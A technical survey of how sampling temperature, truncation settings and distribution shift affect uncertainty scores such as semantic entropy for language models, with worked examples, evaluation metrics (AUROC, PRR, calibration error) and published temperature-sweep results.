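# How decoding settings and distribution shift affect uncertainty estimates from language models

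## Uncertainty scores, decoding settings and the kinds of distribution shift

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An uncertainty score is a number computed for a question or an answer, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A common way to compute one is to ask the model the same question several times. For example, a company's question-answering system might draw five answers to each question from its model, measure how much they disagree, and pass the question to a member of staff when the disagreement is large. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), which describes the software toolkit UQLM, includes code for the scoring step, with five responses per question. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) mention handing doubtful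 cases to a human operator first among the uses of uncertainty scores.

Before this system could run, someone had to choose the number of answers to draw per question (five), the sampling temperature, and the cut-off for disagreement above which a question goes to staff. The temperature controls how much the answers vary from one draw to the next. At a very low temperature, the five answers will agree on almost every question, including those the model gets wrong, and at a very high temperature they will disagree on almost every question. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) draws ten answers at temperature 0.7, while the two best-known papers on measuring disagreement, described below, favoured 0.5 and 1.0.

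These choices cause trouble when nobody knows the best temperature for a new task, or when the application or the model's provider has already fixed it. They also cause trouble when users' questions differ from those used to choose the temperature and the cut-off.

### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature T divides the logits before this conversion, so that token i, with logit zᵢ, gets the probability

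p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three tokens have any real chance: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order.

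Two points on the scale have a plain meaning, which *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. At 1.0 the software samples from the model's raw distribution. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding. (Nothing can divide by zero, so programs treat that value as a special case.)

Other settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 removes Melbourne, because Canberra and Sydney together reach 91%, and leaves Canberra at 73% and Sydney at 27%. A top-k of 2 has the same effect here, but if the model spread its probability over hundreds of plausible tokens, top-k would still keep two, while top-p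 might keep hundreds.

Beam search instead extends several partial answers in parallel, one token at a time, and keeps the ones with the highest total probability so far. It can therefore find an answer that starts with a less likely word but is more probable as a whole. The term "decoding settings" covers the temperature, top-p, top-k and the choice of algorithm.

### The scores

The score that takes the least compute is the sequence probability score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. That probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Papers usually list the score as MSP, for maximum sequence probability, and some researchers compute it as one minus the probability, which ranks answers identically. A longer answer has more token probabilities to multiply, which lowers its probability whatever its quality. Many researchers therefore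 divide the logarithm by the number of tokens, which has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

Token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model could have written but did not. At each position it is −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, and papers report either the average or the maximum over the answer.

Neither score distinguishes doubt about facts from doubt about phrasing. A model torn between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks uncertain by both. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method samples several answers and sorts them into groups by mutual entailment: two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A small model trained to recognise entailment makes these comparisons, and it agreed with hand labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia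 questions, and about 95% on CoQA, which has questions about a supplied passage. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group c and takes the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94 (in natural-log units, or nats). Once the two Paris answers merge, it falls to 0.33. (The table in the 2023 paper prints 0.31 and 0.16 for these cases, which matches the correct values divided by the number of answers or groups.)

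An experiment by Kuhn and colleagues gives reason to expect such a score to work. They drew ten answers per TriviaQA question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly available model. The answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, rescaled the group probabilities to add up to one. They also offered a count-based version, discrete semantic entropy, for models whose probabilities are not available. It replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. In the five-answer system, four votes for Canberra and one for Sydney give 0.50, and a three-two split gives 0.67. With five samples, discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, so a small change to the cut-off may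 have no effect or may send a large block of questions to staff. Neither version detects a learned misconception that the model repeats in every sample, because the answers agree and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors and aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

The two papers differ on decoding settings. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the best results on both of their datasets and warned that the choice of temperature and sampling method can matter a good deal. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), whose team included Kuhn and both 2023 coauthors, drew ten answers at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and reported that they had not found the method particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme. Differences in models and truncation may explain part of the disagreement. The 2023 experiments used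 OPT without instruction tuning, while the 2024 experiments used chat and instruction-tuned models. Truncation at top-p 0.9 also removes many of the unlikely tokens that temperature 1 would otherwise allow.

Similarity scores also use several sampled answers, but they grade how similar each pair is instead of making a yes-or-no decision about shared meaning. They measure similarity by word overlap or by the graded output of an entailment model, then combine the results into one number. This can be the average similarity or a value computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the pairwise similarities.

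P(True) is computed by showing the model its answer and asking whether it is true or false. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability of "True". Papers use the name for different procedures. Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al. also include the sampled answers in the prompt as alternatives, along with worked examples whose correctness they already knew. Seifi, Dorovatas et al. (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, show the model only its own answer.

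Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own reliability. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates explicit numbers from hedging phrases, which a researcher must convert into numbers.

A probe is a small model trained to predict from the language model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues used a logistic regression on the last hidden state as their probe.

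| Score | Needs several samples? | What it reads | Needs labelled examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | No | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | No |
| Token entropy | No | Probabilities over the vocabulary | No |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | Sampled texts and their probabilities | No |
| Count-based semantic entropy | Yes | Sampled texts | No |
| Similarity scores | Yes | Sampled texts | No |
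| P(True) | In some versions | Probability of one token | In some versions |
| Stated confidence | No | The model's own words | No |
| Probe | No | Internal activations | Yes |

Sampling more answers costs more money. Seifi and colleagues count the delivered answer as one unit of cost and put the total at 1 unit for stated confidence, 2 for their version of P(True) and 11 for semantic entropy from ten samples.

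### Measuring whether a score works

Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose five answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which a user reads as probabilities of error. The answers at 0.9 and 0.5 are wrong and the other three are right.

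AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Five of the six pairs here are in the correct order. In the sixth, the wrong answer has a score of 0.5 and the right one has 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

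The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, asks what a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers:

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rest, rejecting by score | 60% | 75% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest, perfect ranking | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest, random rejection (average) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

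Summed over the columns, rejecting by score gains 102 percentage points over random rejection and a perfect ranking gains 135, a ratio of 0.75. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) defines the ratio this way. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means a random one, and a negative value means the score tends to be higher for right answers. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality comes in degrees, as with translations.

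Papers compute PRR over different ranges of rejection rates, though. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after rejecting half of the answers, on the grounds that rejecting more would be impractical in most applications. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops after 10% on one dataset and 30% on another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) continues until every answer is rejected and assigns the empty set a perfect quality of one. In the example, stopping after two rejections lowers the PRR for the same five scores from 0.75 to 0.39, so values from different papers are comparable only where the ranges match.

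Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by score and compares the average predicted error rate in each bin with the actual one. If the three highest scores go in one bin and the two lowest in another, the predicted and actual error rates are both 67% in the high bin, while in the low bin the predicted rate is 15% and the actual rate is zero. Weighted by bin size, the calibration error is 0.06. Dividing every score by ten raises it to 0.37 but leaves AUROC and PRR unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score can also have zero calibration error without ranking the answers at all. This happens when every answer gets the same score, equal to the overall error rate (0.4 here).

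Semantic entropy is not a probability, so nobody can check its calibration directly. To check it, Seifi and colleagues first fit a curve that maps scores to error rates, using at most 60 labelled questions from each benchmark. The curve also depends on the data used to fit it.

All these measures also depend on what counts as a wrong answer. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if it overlapped enough with the reference text, then tried stricter rules. On TriviaQA, the stricter rules lowered the model's accuracy from 51% to 39% but hardly changed the AUROC of semantic entropy. On CoQA, which has longer answers, requiring an exact match lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67.

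Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and about 0.69 for both ordinary entropy and the probe. Vashurin and colleagues found plain sequence probability hard to beat on short outputs. Its PRR was 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters but 0.26 on outputs longer than 210 characters, where a similarity score based on entailment had a PRR of 0.63. Short outputs come mostly from multiple-choice questions and long ones from tasks such as summarisation, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

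Even with a good ranking, the company still has to choose a cut-off. Seifi and colleagues tested twelve models on questions about images and measured the share of questions a system could answer using each score while keeping its error rate on those answers below 20%. With the best single score, the system could answer 46% on average. The models answered 61% of all the questions correctly, so a perfect ranking would have let the system answer at least 61%.

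### Two kinds of shift, and changes of wording

Distribution shift means that the inputs a system receives differ from the inputs its makers used to build it. For a language model, the inputs its makers used can refer to two separate bodies of data.

Model shift is a difference between the inputs and the data used to train the language model itself. For example, a question might concern a drug approved after training ended, which would probably make the model's answer less accurate. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting doubt distributional uncertainty.

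Tuning shift is a difference between the inputs and the data used to choose a temperature or threshold, or to train a probe. It can occur without model shift. For example, if a company chose its threshold on school arithmetic and its users ask well-known trivia questions, the threshold can be wrong for those questions even if every fact appeared many times in the model's training data.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested tuning shift in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* by choosing thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another. For most scores, the thresholds missed their targets by more when the data differed. Farquhar and colleagues similarly trained their probe on one dataset and tested it on others. Neither design measures model shift, because that would require comparing the test questions with the language model's training data, which developers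 often keep private.

Changing the wording of a prompt is a different kind of shift, because the question and its correct answer stay the same. Bakman and colleagues tested this separately by adding typing errors, putting three earlier questions and answers before the new one as chat history, or inserting an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation. Most scores kept their PRR under typing errors and chat history. The instruction to be confident lowered PRR on several datasets, and probability-based scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were among the worst affected.

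### Unknown settings, fixed settings and separate settings

An operator who can set any temperature but has no labelled examples from the task has an unknown setting and needs a way to choose the temperature. Researchers who hold the test labels can find the temperature that scores best on the test set. This oracle temperature is useful as an upper reference, but no real user can know it in advance. An operator whose provider or application dictates the temperature has a fixed setting. Knowing the oracle temperature would not help this operator, who needs an uncertainty score that works at the given temperature.

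If the provider returns logits, the operator can sometimes correct the score after generation by computing it with a different temperature from the one used to sample the text. This scoring temperature doesn't change the tokens that were sampled. Seifi and colleagues note that nobody can reconstruct a run at temperature 1 from logits stored during a run at 0.1, since a single different token changes every distribution after it.

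The delivered answer and the samples used to score it don't have to share decoding settings either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) makes this point explicitly, and the original experiments on semantic entropy already used different settings for the two. Kuhn and colleagues judged correctness on an answer from beam search with five beams and computed the score from answers sampled token by token. Farquhar and colleagues judged an answer drawn at temperature 0.1 and scored samples drawn at temperature 1. Seifi and colleagues also delivered answers at temperature 0.1, and a second pass at 1.0 used only for scoring raised the AUROC of maximum token entropy on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75.

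Generating the answer shown to users at a low temperature can also protect its accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that six of thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. An application can show users only answers generated at 0.1 and still draw the samples for its uncertainty score at 1.0, provided its operator pays for the extra generation and the provider accepts a different temperature for those requests.

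## Theory: how temperature and truncation change an uncertainty score

Raising the temperature raises the entropy of the next token for practically every question, but it rises much faster for some questions than for others, so the order of two questions ranked by entropy can reverse. If the ranking stayed the same, an operator could compensate fully by moving the cut-off.

### How entropy responds to temperature

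The softmax formula has a second form that makes the effect easy to work out by hand. If token i has probability p(i) at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p(i; T) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T).

Applying a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every probability before rescaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, so anyone who has the full set of log-probabilities can apply a temperature without the logits.

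As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability and the entropy falls to zero. (Two tokens tied for first place would split it and leave an entropy of log 2.) As T grows without limit, all tokens approach the same probability, and the entropy approaches log V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that ceiling is 11.8 nats. Between the two limits the entropy never falls as the temperature rises. Mattei and Loureiro derive the rate of change, which in terms of T is

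dH/dT = Var(z) / T³,

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the probabilities at temperature T. When a few answers have nearly equal logits and the rest have almost no chance, the variance is small and temperature hardly moves the entropy. One strong favourite with a tail of weak alternatives makes the variance large.

The formula also implies that entropy ranks questions by the gap between the two highest logits at very low temperatures, and by how widely the logits vary over the whole vocabulary at very high ones. That vocabulary includes thousands of tokens that no sensible answer would contain.

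### Why only the order matters

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them, such as doubling or taking logarithms, leaves it unchanged. For example, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides semantic entropy by log k, where k is the number of samples, to make values comparable across different k. This cannot change the AUROC when k is fixed.

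As long as the delivered answers stay the same, temperature can therefore change discrimination only by changing how the scores rank the questions, which includes creating or breaking ties. If the operator also generates those answers at the new temperature, some will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the AUROC can change even if every score is unchanged.

When each question has only two possible answers, changing the temperature cannot reorder the questions by uncertainty. The more probable answer has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two logits, so the question with the smaller gap is more uncertain at every temperature. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a proof. A different scoring temperature therefore cannot change the ranking by P(True) if the score uses only the probabilities of "True" and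 "False", rescaled to add up to one. With three or more possible answers, uncertainty also depends on the number of weak alternatives, so changing the temperature can reorder the questions.

### A worked example

Treat each answer as a single token. Question A has two possible answers, and question B has a favourite and five unlikely alternatives.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.7 and five at 0.06 |
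| Probabilities at T = 0.5 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.96 and five at 0.007 |
| Entropy at T = 1 (nats) | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Entropy at T = 0.5 (nats) | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Chance that five samples all agree, T = 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Chance that five samples all agree, T = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

B has higher entropy than A at temperature 1 but lower entropy at 0.5. The order reverses because B's logits vary more. At temperature 1 their variance is 1.27, compared with 0.04 for A, which makes B's entropy about 32 times as sensitive to temperature. The two entropies are equal at a temperature of about 0.73, between the 0.5 that Kuhn and colleagues favoured and the 1.0 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

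Temperature 1 gives the better ranking of A and B if the model gets A right and B wrong, and temperature 0.5 does in the opposite case. An operator without labelled answers cannot tell which case is more common.

The temperature at which the order changes depends on the score. When uncertainty is measured by the probability of the most likely answer, A is the more uncertain question at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1, and the order changes only above about 1.27. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes in which the order of confidence is B, A, C at temperature 0.3; A, B, C at 1; and A, C, B at 3.

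Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reorders every pair of inputs whose entropies cross once in between, as A's and B's do. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the condition for such a crossing but concludes that it affects only a vanishingly small set of inputs, because two confidence values are equal only at isolated temperatures. Exact equality is rare, but the two inputs remain reordered past the temperature where they cross. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a real model. On easy and medium competition problems, correct solutions had higher token entropy than incorrect ones at low temperatures and lower entropy at high ones.

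### What truncation deletes

Top-k and top-p sampling delete the least likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest, so drawing more samples never recovers a deleted token. This truncation lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged and, like temperature, affects some questions far more than others.

In the example, a top-k of 2 doesn't change question A, but it removes four of B's weak answers. At temperature 1, this lowers B's entropy from 1.09 to 0.28, so B's entropy is now lower than A's. A top-p of 0.9 removes only one weak answer, and B still has the higher entropy, at 0.92. Applying a temperature of 0.5 first raises the probability of B's favourite answer to 0.96, so the same top-p removes all five weak answers. Every sample for B is then identical, and its entropy is zero. Readers therefore need the truncation settings as well as the temperature to know what distribution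 the samples came from.

Truncation can also affect the score when the samples are complete, because many providers return probabilities for only the top few tokens. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, put an upper bound on the entropy this leaves out. If the K reported tokens leave a probability of Q for the others, and sampling allows only the top S tokens, the missing entropy is at most

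Q × [log₂(S − K) − log₂ Q] bits.

On 180,000 tokens from the open model Mistral-Small-3.1, the median Q was below 0.0001 with ten reported tokens. With S = 50, this makes the bound a negligible 0.002 bits or so. But the median mostly reflects tokens the model was sure of, and the missing part can be larger at the few uncertain tokens that matter most for detecting errors.

### Longer answers and shared meanings

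Software applies the temperature to one token at a time. For answers of several tokens, this is not the same as raising each whole answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows the difference with two-token answers made of the letters a and b. With their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, "ab" has 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" have 0.28 each.

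| | "ab" | "ba" | "bb" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| 0.5, applied to whole answers | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.5, applied token by token | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

Applied token by token, the lower temperature makes the most probable answer, "ab", less likely. The letter b is the more common first token, with probability 0.56, so squaring the probabilities favours it, even though each answer that starts with b is less probable than "ab". The entropy over whole answers rises slightly as the temperature falls, which cannot happen with a single token. Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token model whose entropy falls, rises and falls again as the temperature drops. It is still unknown whether real language models do this to any important degree.

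The discrepancy comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that token-level temperature divides by a different total at each step, which depends on the tokens already written. Whole-answer temperature divides once, by the total over all possible answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two agree exactly on the final token, because nothing follows it. The calculation for questions A and B is therefore exact for one-token answers but only a guide for longer ones.

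When answers are grouped by meaning, lowering the temperature can also change which meaning is most probable, even for short answers. Suppose a model can express the right answer in ten ways, each with probability 0.07, and a wrong answer in one way, with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, the right meaning has 70% of the probability. If each phrasing is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and renormalises them, which reduces that share to 35% because squaring penalises a meaning whose probability is spread over many phrasings. The most common meaning among the samples would then usually be the wrong one.

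### What few samples add

An operator has to estimate entropy from a handful of sampled answers. Five draws cannot include all six of question B's possible answers, so count-based entropy at temperature 1 averages 0.65 for B, against a true value of 1.09. For A it averages 0.56, against 0.67. The gap between the two questions therefore shrinks from about 0.42 to about 0.09.

Sampling noise is also large relative to the remaining signal. With five draws per question at temperature 1, B ranks as more uncertain 46% of the time and A 36%. At 0.5, A ranks as more uncertain 77% of the time and B 4%. The remaining cases at each temperature are ties. All five draws for B agree 83% of the time at 0.5. The order is more reliable at this temperature but not necessarily more useful, since B's most likely answer may be wrong.

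At low enough temperatures, any count-based score is zero for nearly all questions, which pulls its AUROC towards 0.5. Exact entropy also shrinks towards zero, but its values still differ between questions, so it still ranks them.

An entropy estimate that uses the answers' probabilities is less coarse than one based on counts. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that it depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a rare sentence, because the negative logarithm of a rare sentence's probability is very large.

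Small samples may be less harmful in practice than the example suggests. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. AUROC changed little, while calibration improved up to about ten samples. Most pairs of questions in that dataset are presumably easier to tell apart than A and B.

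### Sampling temperature and scoring temperature

The example used the same temperature to sample answers and to compute their entropy, but the scoring temperature can differ from the sampling temperature. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised using a scoring temperature alone for classifiers, where it changes the reported confidence but never the predicted class.

Moslonka and colleagues report that the OpenAI API and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities computed from the raw logits, whatever the sampling temperature. Uncertainty scores that use these log-probabilities unchanged are therefore computed at temperature 1. This keeps token entropy informative when the operator samples at a low temperature, but the score still depends on sampling because each token's distribution depends on the tokens sampled before it.

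| Score | Effect of sampling temperature | Effect of scoring temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Only through the answer it scores | Direct |
| Token entropy | Only through the answer it scores | Direct |
| Semantic entropy | Direct, through the samples | Direct |
| Count-based semantic entropy | Direct, through the samples | None |
| Similarity scores | Direct, through the samples | None |
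| P(True) | Through the answer and any sampled alternatives in the prompt | Direct |
| Stated confidence | Through the answer and the wording of the confidence statement | None |
| Probe | Only through the answer it reads | None |

Only one of the two versions of semantic entropy uses the answers' probabilities. In the form that Lamb and colleagues give, that version weights each group in proportion to the sum of p(y)^(1/|y|) over the group's answers, where |y| is the length of answer y in tokens. Changing the scoring temperature changes p(y) but not the number of answers, so it can't correct a count-based score. If all five samples agree because the sampling temperature was too low, only new samples will help.

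Mixing the temperatures can also change what a score estimates. The average negative log-probability of sampled answers estimates entropy if the samples and the probabilities share a temperature. Samples drawn at temperature 0.5 and scored at temperature 1 would average 0.64 for question A and 0.44 for question B. These values are cross-entropies, which measure how surprising samples from one distribution are under another. They match neither row of entropies in the worked example, although here they rank the two questions in the same order as the entropies at temperature 0.5.

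### The theoretical case for temperature 1

One reason to prefer temperature 1 is that base models, which are trained only to predict text, learn using the unscaled probabilities, which are those at temperature 1. Their training minimises cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this training can also make the model calibrated over meanings, although the loss does not measure meaning.

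One definition of semantic calibration uses answers sampled at temperature 1 and grouped by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the probability of the largest group. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where the confidence is 70%.

Suppose instead that the model is right on only 60% of those questions. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it could shift probability away from every phrasing in the largest group until the group has 60%. This easy adjustment would lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss.

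Applying that theorem to a real model takes two more steps, and neither has a complete proof. One is that training makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The other is that these adjustments are easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. This requires predicting how likely the model is to give a Paris-type answer, but not whether Paris is right. The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training data, so what this report calls model shift can break the calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a dataset that fails this requirement.

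More than 650 experiments tested the predictions on mathematics and factual questions, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models that wrote out their reasoning first were poorly calibrated on mathematics, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. On school arithmetic, these models' most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

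Instruction tuning can invalidate the argument by replacing the loss. Suppose the model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for question A are correct. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the model keeps them. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer instead favours always choosing the more likely answer, which scores 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.52 for sampling from 0.6 and 0.4. This pushes the model's confidence in that answer towards 100%, even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time.

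Not all instruction tuning does this, since supervised fine-tuning on example answers also uses cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, though it compares only one family of models. Many other tuned models in the study were overconfident at temperature 1. Lamb and colleagues fit the temperature of instruction-tuned models on labelled data.

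Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 in all of these experiments, so their results show that base models are often calibrated at that temperature, but not how quickly calibration worsens at 0.8 or 1.2. Even when a model is calibrated at temperature 1, another temperature may be better for ranking answers by entropy. Suppose the probabilities in the worked example are calibrated and the system always gives the most probable answer. It will be wrong on 40% of questions like A and 30% of questions like B. At temperature 1, the probability of the most probable answer correctly ranks A as more uncertain than B, but entropy does so only at temperatures below about 0.73.

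## Experiments that vary the temperature on a single dataset

In a temperature sweep, researchers ask a model the same questions at several temperatures, compute the uncertainty scores at each one and compare their AUROC. In theory, AUROC could rise or fall, because changing the temperature can improve or worsen how the scores rank the questions. In some published sweeps, AUROC rises steadily with temperature. In others it hardly changes, and in one it rose on one dataset and fell on another.

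The results of these experiments depend heavily on which answer the researchers mark as right or wrong. Some generate that answer once, usually by greedy decoding, and vary the temperature only for the extra samples used to compute the uncertainty score. Others generate a new answer at every temperature, which changes the set of errors that the score is meant to detect.

### Sweeps with a fixed answer

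Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, asked whether fine-tuning a model on question answering makes its errors easier to detect. They ran their main experiments at temperature 1 and added a small sweep as a check. It used the instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about 2,000 TriviaQA questions and ten samples per question. These are the AUROC values before fine-tuning:

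| Score | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.0, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.859 |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.863 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.782 | one seed only |

SelfCheckGPT counts how many samples support the delivered answer. The degree of uncertainty measure is a similarity score. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the samples, without grouping them by meaning. The last column comes from the main experiments, which repeated the sampling with three random seeds.

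Semantic entropy is flat over this range. SelfCheckGPT seems to gain 0.032 between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, but the run at 1.0 scored above the three-seed mean for that temperature. Using that mean reduces the gain to 0.017, and single runs at 1.0 have a standard deviation of 0.010. There may be a small real gain, but this sweep isn't enough to establish it.

Hu and colleagues left sequence probability out of the sweep because the sampling temperature does not affect it in their set-up. This implies that the graded answer stayed the same throughout. Their results for semantic entropy changed little with temperature, which fits the report by Farquhar and colleagues that the method is not very sensitive to sampling. This doesn't contradict Kuhn and colleagues, because their preferred temperature of 0.5 lies just outside the range Hu and colleagues tested.

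Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that temperature did matter for questions about images. Their method samples several answers, adding a little fresh random noise to the original image each time. It then groups the answers by meaning, picks one representative per group and computes the average distance between representatives, weighted by group size. The graded answer always comes from greedy decoding on the original image.

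The sweep used two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, on AOKVQA, a set of image questions that also require general knowledge. Temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 gave the best AUROC for both models. Lower temperatures made the answers too similar. More samples also helped, with the largest gains between 5 and about 15 and little improvement after that. Huy and colleagues plot these results without printing the values, so the loss in AUROC at a temperature of 0.6 is hard to estimate.

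Adding noise to the input can also make a model's answers more varied. In another experiment from the same study, with the temperature fixed at 1, adding noise to the images raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma3. Huy and colleagues had found that the model was so confident about some deliberately misleading images that sampling produced nearly the same wrong answer every time. Noise made the answers to these images more varied. A higher temperature might do that too, but it would also make the model's answers more erratic on images it interprets correctly.

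### Opposite results on two datasets

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of tasks. It tests error detectors that need only a model's text and token probabilities, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, and draws ten samples per question by default. Higher temperatures generally made the samples more diverse but did not consistently raise AUROC.

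The contrast is clearest for a classifier trained on about 200 labelled questions per dataset, using both the disagreement between samples and token-probability statistics. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered its AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several acceptable answers. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, the same change raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.706.

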